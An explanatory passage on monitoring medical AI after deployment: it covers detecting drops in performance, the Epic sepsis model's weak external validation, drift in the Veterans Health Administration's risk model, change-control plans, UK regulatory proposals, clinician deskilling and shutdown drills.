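With 1,000 cancers, a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% would be obvious. Even a fall to 87% would produce about 130 misses, more than three standard deviations above the expected 100. But the clinics have to use the same software version and agree on what counts as a miss. They should also compare each clinic's results with the others', because good results at 49 clinics can hide a broken scanner at the fiftieth.

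The calculation leaves out another delay, the time it takes to discover an error. A missed cancer may not come to light for a year or more, so the pooled count could reach 20 long after the fault began.

Hospitals also need faster signals, and the simplest is the number of alerts. In the screening example, the image reader raised 108 alerts per 1,000 women, with a standard deviation of about 10, so 160 in the next thousand would justify an immediate check. Counting alerts works well for detecting faults that produce false alarms, but it is useless for the fault in the table, because a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% would reduce the expected number only from 108 to 107.

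A hospital can detect that fault quickly by testing every update on a fixed set of old scans, as the Norwegian researchers did. If a new version misses 100 of 500 known cancers and the old one missed 50, the hospital will know the same afternoon. Because the old scans stay the same, the test cannot detect a change in the scanners or the patients, so the hospital still needs the slower count.

### The Epic sepsis model

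Epic, a leading American supplier of electronic patient records, offered a model that predicts sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals used it, including the University of Michigan's. In April 2020 Michigan switched off the alerts because COVID-19 had filled the hospital with feverish patients and the model was producing spurious warnings (Finlayson et al., 2021, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*).

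Michigan was not unusual. Wong and colleagues (2021) counted the model's alerts at 24 American hospitals and found that the daily total rose by 43% in the first weeks of the pandemic, although the number of patients fell by 35%. Some of those patients were sicker than usual, so the extra alerts were not necessarily all false. But staff could see the rise without waiting to learn who had sepsis. Pausing the alerts spared nurses and doctors many interruptions when they had least time for them.

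The model also performed poorly on patients from before the pandemic. In a separate study, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong and colleagues applied it to 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them. At the threshold the researchers studied, the results would have been:

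| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Epic's sepsis model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. It scored 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, while Epic's documents reported scores between 0.76 and 0.83. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not treated with antibiotics in time, the patients it could have helped most.

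Epic objected that the researchers had not done the local tuning it expects before a hospital uses the model. Tuning the threshold could have reduced either missed cases or false alerts by increasing the other. It could not have raised the 0.63, which summarises performance across all thresholds, but retraining the model on Michigan's patients might have.

In October 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model. The company now recommended training it on each hospital's own patients, had adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, and no longer used a doctor's order for antibiotics as an input. A model that relies on such orders partly predicts what doctors already suspect. Kamran and colleagues (2024) found evidence of this problem in Michigan records from before the overhaul. The model scored 0.62 on predictions made before patients met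 the criteria for sepsis. When the researchers also excluded predictions made after clinicians had begun to act, it scored 0.47, no better than guessing.

Local training should make the model fit each hospital better, but it also makes monitoring harder. If 200 hospitals each train their own version, a good result at one is weaker evidence that the other 199 versions work well, and investigators can no longer pool the hospitals' results as if they came from one product.

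### False positives at the Veterans Health Administration

Pooled monitoring is easier for the Veterans Health Administration, which applies one risk model to more than five million patients a year. The model estimates each veteran's chance of entering hospital or dying within 90 days, and the administration treats those in the top tenth as high-risk. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) recalculated the scores for 2016 to 2020 and compared them with what happened to the patients early in the following year.

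The positive predictive value fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, and the share of healthy veterans whom the model wrongly flagged rose from 8.5% to 8.8%. That small rise added about 18,300 false positives to some 450,000. Kolla and colleagues found no significant change between 2016 and 2018. Most of the shift in the patients' data came with the pandemic, when veterans visited clinics less and used telehealth more. A yearly review would have been reassuring until then, so hospitals should also review a model after any sudden change in how they work.

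The model's predictive value seems to have fallen mostly because fewer veterans went into hospital or died. Their share dropped from 3.8% to 3.0%, while the administration kept flagging the top tenth. Even if the model had still found 48.4% of these veterans, as it did at the start, its predictive value would have dropped to about 14.4%, very close to the observed figure. The model was therefore about as good as before at identifying the veterans who would fall ill.

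Rolling back to an older version of the model would probably not have helped, and retraining it without the inputs that had shifted did not reduce the drift. Flagging fewer people might have raised the predictive value, but it would have missed more veterans who later fell ill. The administration also uses the high-risk group to measure how many seriously ill veterans receive palliative care. With more false positives in the group, that measure can change even if care has not.

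### Approving updates before they exist

If monitoring reveals a fault in the model, the maker has to correct it, and regulation can slow the correction. In the United States, a company usually needs a new FDA authorization for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, a federal statute has allowed an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the company describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again.

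The maker of the image reader might plan to retrain it twice a year on images from new scanners. The plan could require each version to find at least 90% of the 500 cancers in a test set kept out of training, with the detection rate falling by no more than two percentage points in any age group. If a new version finds 91% overall but falls from 88% to 83% in women under 50, the company cannot release it under the plan. The company also cannot use the plan to turn a program that reads mammograms into one that recommends treatment.

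Such plans let companies correct known faults quickly and require them to define failure before they have a product to sell. But a company that tests 20 candidate versions on the same 500 cancers may eventually find one that passes by luck, so the plan should limit repeated testing or require fresh scans. The plan also covers only changes the company makes, so unless it requires monitoring, it may not prompt anyone to act when the patients change but the software does not.

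The UK's National Commission calls for these plans in its sixth recommendation, Mondaq reports. The MHRA has promised draft guidance by December 2026 on managing changes to AI devices, according to the law firm Mills & Reeve.

### L-plates, monitoring and fines in the UK

The Commission, whose recommendations the government has accepted, also proposes staged authorisation, which the MHRA compares to the L-plates on a learner driver's car. Hospitals would first use a new model under close supervision and tight limits, and the company would receive fuller authorisation only after the model had performed safely in practice.

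HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* adds that the early hospitals would have to show they were ready for AI, with extra risk controls in place. This would protect the first patients and produce the evidence from real care that most products lack. But a well-staffed teaching hospital that has volunteered for the scheme may catch errors that a small clinic would miss. The final stage should therefore include some ordinary hospitals, so that the early restrictions aren't lifted before anyone has seen how the software performs without expert supervision.

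The Commission wants devices to be monitored continuously after authorisation for as long as they are in use, with more regular performance reports and a process for manufacturers to report deterioration. HTN reports that 65% of respondents to the earlier call for evidence thought more needed to be done on post-market surveillance, although the respondents had chosen to take part. Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, which did research for the Commission, said the real test would be whether the NHS has the capacity and skills to monitor AI at this scale. Requiring every hospital to monitor its software will achieve little if each keeps separate records covering only two cancers a week.

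The Commission proposes stronger enforcement, including fines for manufacturers that break the rules. Eastern Eye's *Can rules built for stethoscopes and plasters keep up* reports a further power to remove a product's regulatory approval if it stops working effectively. A fine could persuade a company to withdraw a faulty product even when doing so would lose it money. It could also discourage the company from reporting deterioration, so the penalty for concealing a fault should be much larger than any penalty for having one.

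A regulator must also know a product exists before it can suspend it. According to HTN, the Commission found that companies self-declare many AI products as Class I, the lowest-risk category of device, which limits understanding of their risks. Some of these products may need outside scrutiny before hospitals use them. Many AI scribes are not legally devices, and for these products the strongest steps in the table depend on the supplier and the hospital's contract.

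None of this is in force yet. Burges Salmon lists stronger post-market assurance and safe updating among the MHRA's priorities for the next year. The Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026) says that the next phase of AI Airlock, the MHRA's programme for testing AI devices under supervision, will focus on monitoring after release. The Health Bill would go further. Arnold & Porter writes that it would enable a licensing system in which the MHRA could assess devices itself instead of relying on outside bodies, with the details left to later regulations.

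### What patients lose when the software goes off

A faulty system can still be better than the alternative. In the MASAI trial, screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. If a fault reduced the AI-supported rate to 77%, switching off the AI might leave more cancers undetected until a corrected version arrived. The trigger for a shutdown should therefore depend on how well the fallback performs. A hospital that compares the software only with the software's past results may turn it off too soon.

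That argument assumes the hospital knows how large the fault is. When errors are severe and nobody can explain them, last month's average is a poor guide to next week, so it makes sense to shut the system down before investigating.

The fallback also requires enough staff to do the work without AI. AI-supported screening in MASAI required 44% fewer readings, so a screening programme that had cut its staff to match would need almost 80% more readings on the day it switched the AI off. If it could not find enough radiologists, women would wait longer for results, and the delay might harm more of them than the AI's fault would. The same problem would arise outside hospitals, since Eastern Eye reports that around 40% of British GPs use AI scribes. Withdrawing a popular one would leave thousands of doctors with hours of extra typing at once.

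Dependence on a supplier can make the decision even harder. The hospital may have no copy of the earlier version, and the AI may be part of a record system the hospital cannot do without. If the supplier goes bankrupt, there may be nobody to repair the software. Hospitals can partly protect themselves through contracts that require the supplier to keep old versions, hand over logs and let them disable the AI without shutting down the rest of the system. In its twenty-eighth recommendation, the Commission calls for contracts that specify who must provide each risk control. HTN quotes the Commission's concern that frontline staff could otherwise be "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities".

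### Whether doctors lose skill

The fallback may also have become worse since the hospital last relied on it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) examined this at four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors find polyps during colonoscopy. The 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. The usual measure is the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer.

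| Colonoscopies | Patients | Adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, in the three months before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, in the three months after | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, in the three months after | 734 | 25.3% |

The doctors' unaided detection rate fell by six percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5. The researchers suggest that doctors who get used to the AI's prompts become less attentive when it is off. If so, doctors at a hospital that switched off its AI would detect less than if the hospital had never bought it.

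Critics doubt that a loss of skill was the cause. The study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies almost doubled after the AI arrived, from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures.

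The third row of the table supports the critics. The detection rate with AI was lower than the rate without it before its introduction, although other trials have generally found that AI raises detection. Loss of skill could explain the drop only if it outweighed the AI's help. A heavier workload or a change in the patients would explain it more easily. The study is a good reason to measure unaided performance, but weak evidence that using AI for a few months harms it.

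A better study would randomly assign doctors to use AI all the time, some of the time or not at all, then test all of them without it after a year. Sebin and Karaman Sebin write that loss of skill, dependence on vendors and the effects of retiring a system are poorly quantified. In the meantime, a hospital could schedule regular sessions without AI to keep its doctors in practice, but patients in those sessions would go without whatever benefit the AI provides.

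### What a shutdown drill should test

Hospitals hold drills for fires and power cuts, and they could hold them for the loss of an AI system too. Sebin and Karaman Sebin call for studies of planned downtime, and researchers could use these drills for such studies at little extra cost.

The drill should begin with the decision to stop the system. At a time known only to the organisers, someone tells the executive on call that the image reader's missed cancers have reached the agreed limit. The organisers check whether she knows she has the authority to stop it, and whether her deputy can do so if she is on a plane. They time how long it takes from the call to the last AI result on anyone's screen. They also phone the supplier on a Sunday, because a rollback that needs the supplier's engineer can't start until the engineer answers.

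Turning off the software may not remove its earlier outputs. The worklist may still be in the order the AI gave it, and scans it removed as low-risk the night before may still be missing. An AI scribe may have left unsigned drafts in a queue. Staff should find and clear all of these during the drill. Every screen should also show that the software is off, so that nobody takes the absence of a flag as reassurance.

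The clinic then has to work without the image reader for long enough to find out whether it can. If 100 mammograms arrive and each now needs two human readers, the organisers should record how many are unread by evening. One day's scans will contain too few cancers to measure the radiologists' unaided skill, so the organisers can add old scans with known diagnoses, as in the proposed trial of explanations. The image reader should keep running with its results hidden from the radiologists, and someone outside the drill should check any scan that it flags and they pass, to prevent the drill from harming patients.

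The team should also practise using the logs to list every patient whose scan the suspect version assessed since the last date the hospital knows it worked. If the supplier has deleted the records, or nobody logged the version number, the hospital needs to find out in a drill, before a real fault occurs.

Restarting the software needs its own rule, because pressure to bring it back will build as unread scans pile up. The person who approves the restart should see the retest results and should not be responsible for the growing waiting list. For the first week, the software could run without sending alerts while staff compare its results with their own. Alerts could then return one clinic at a time.
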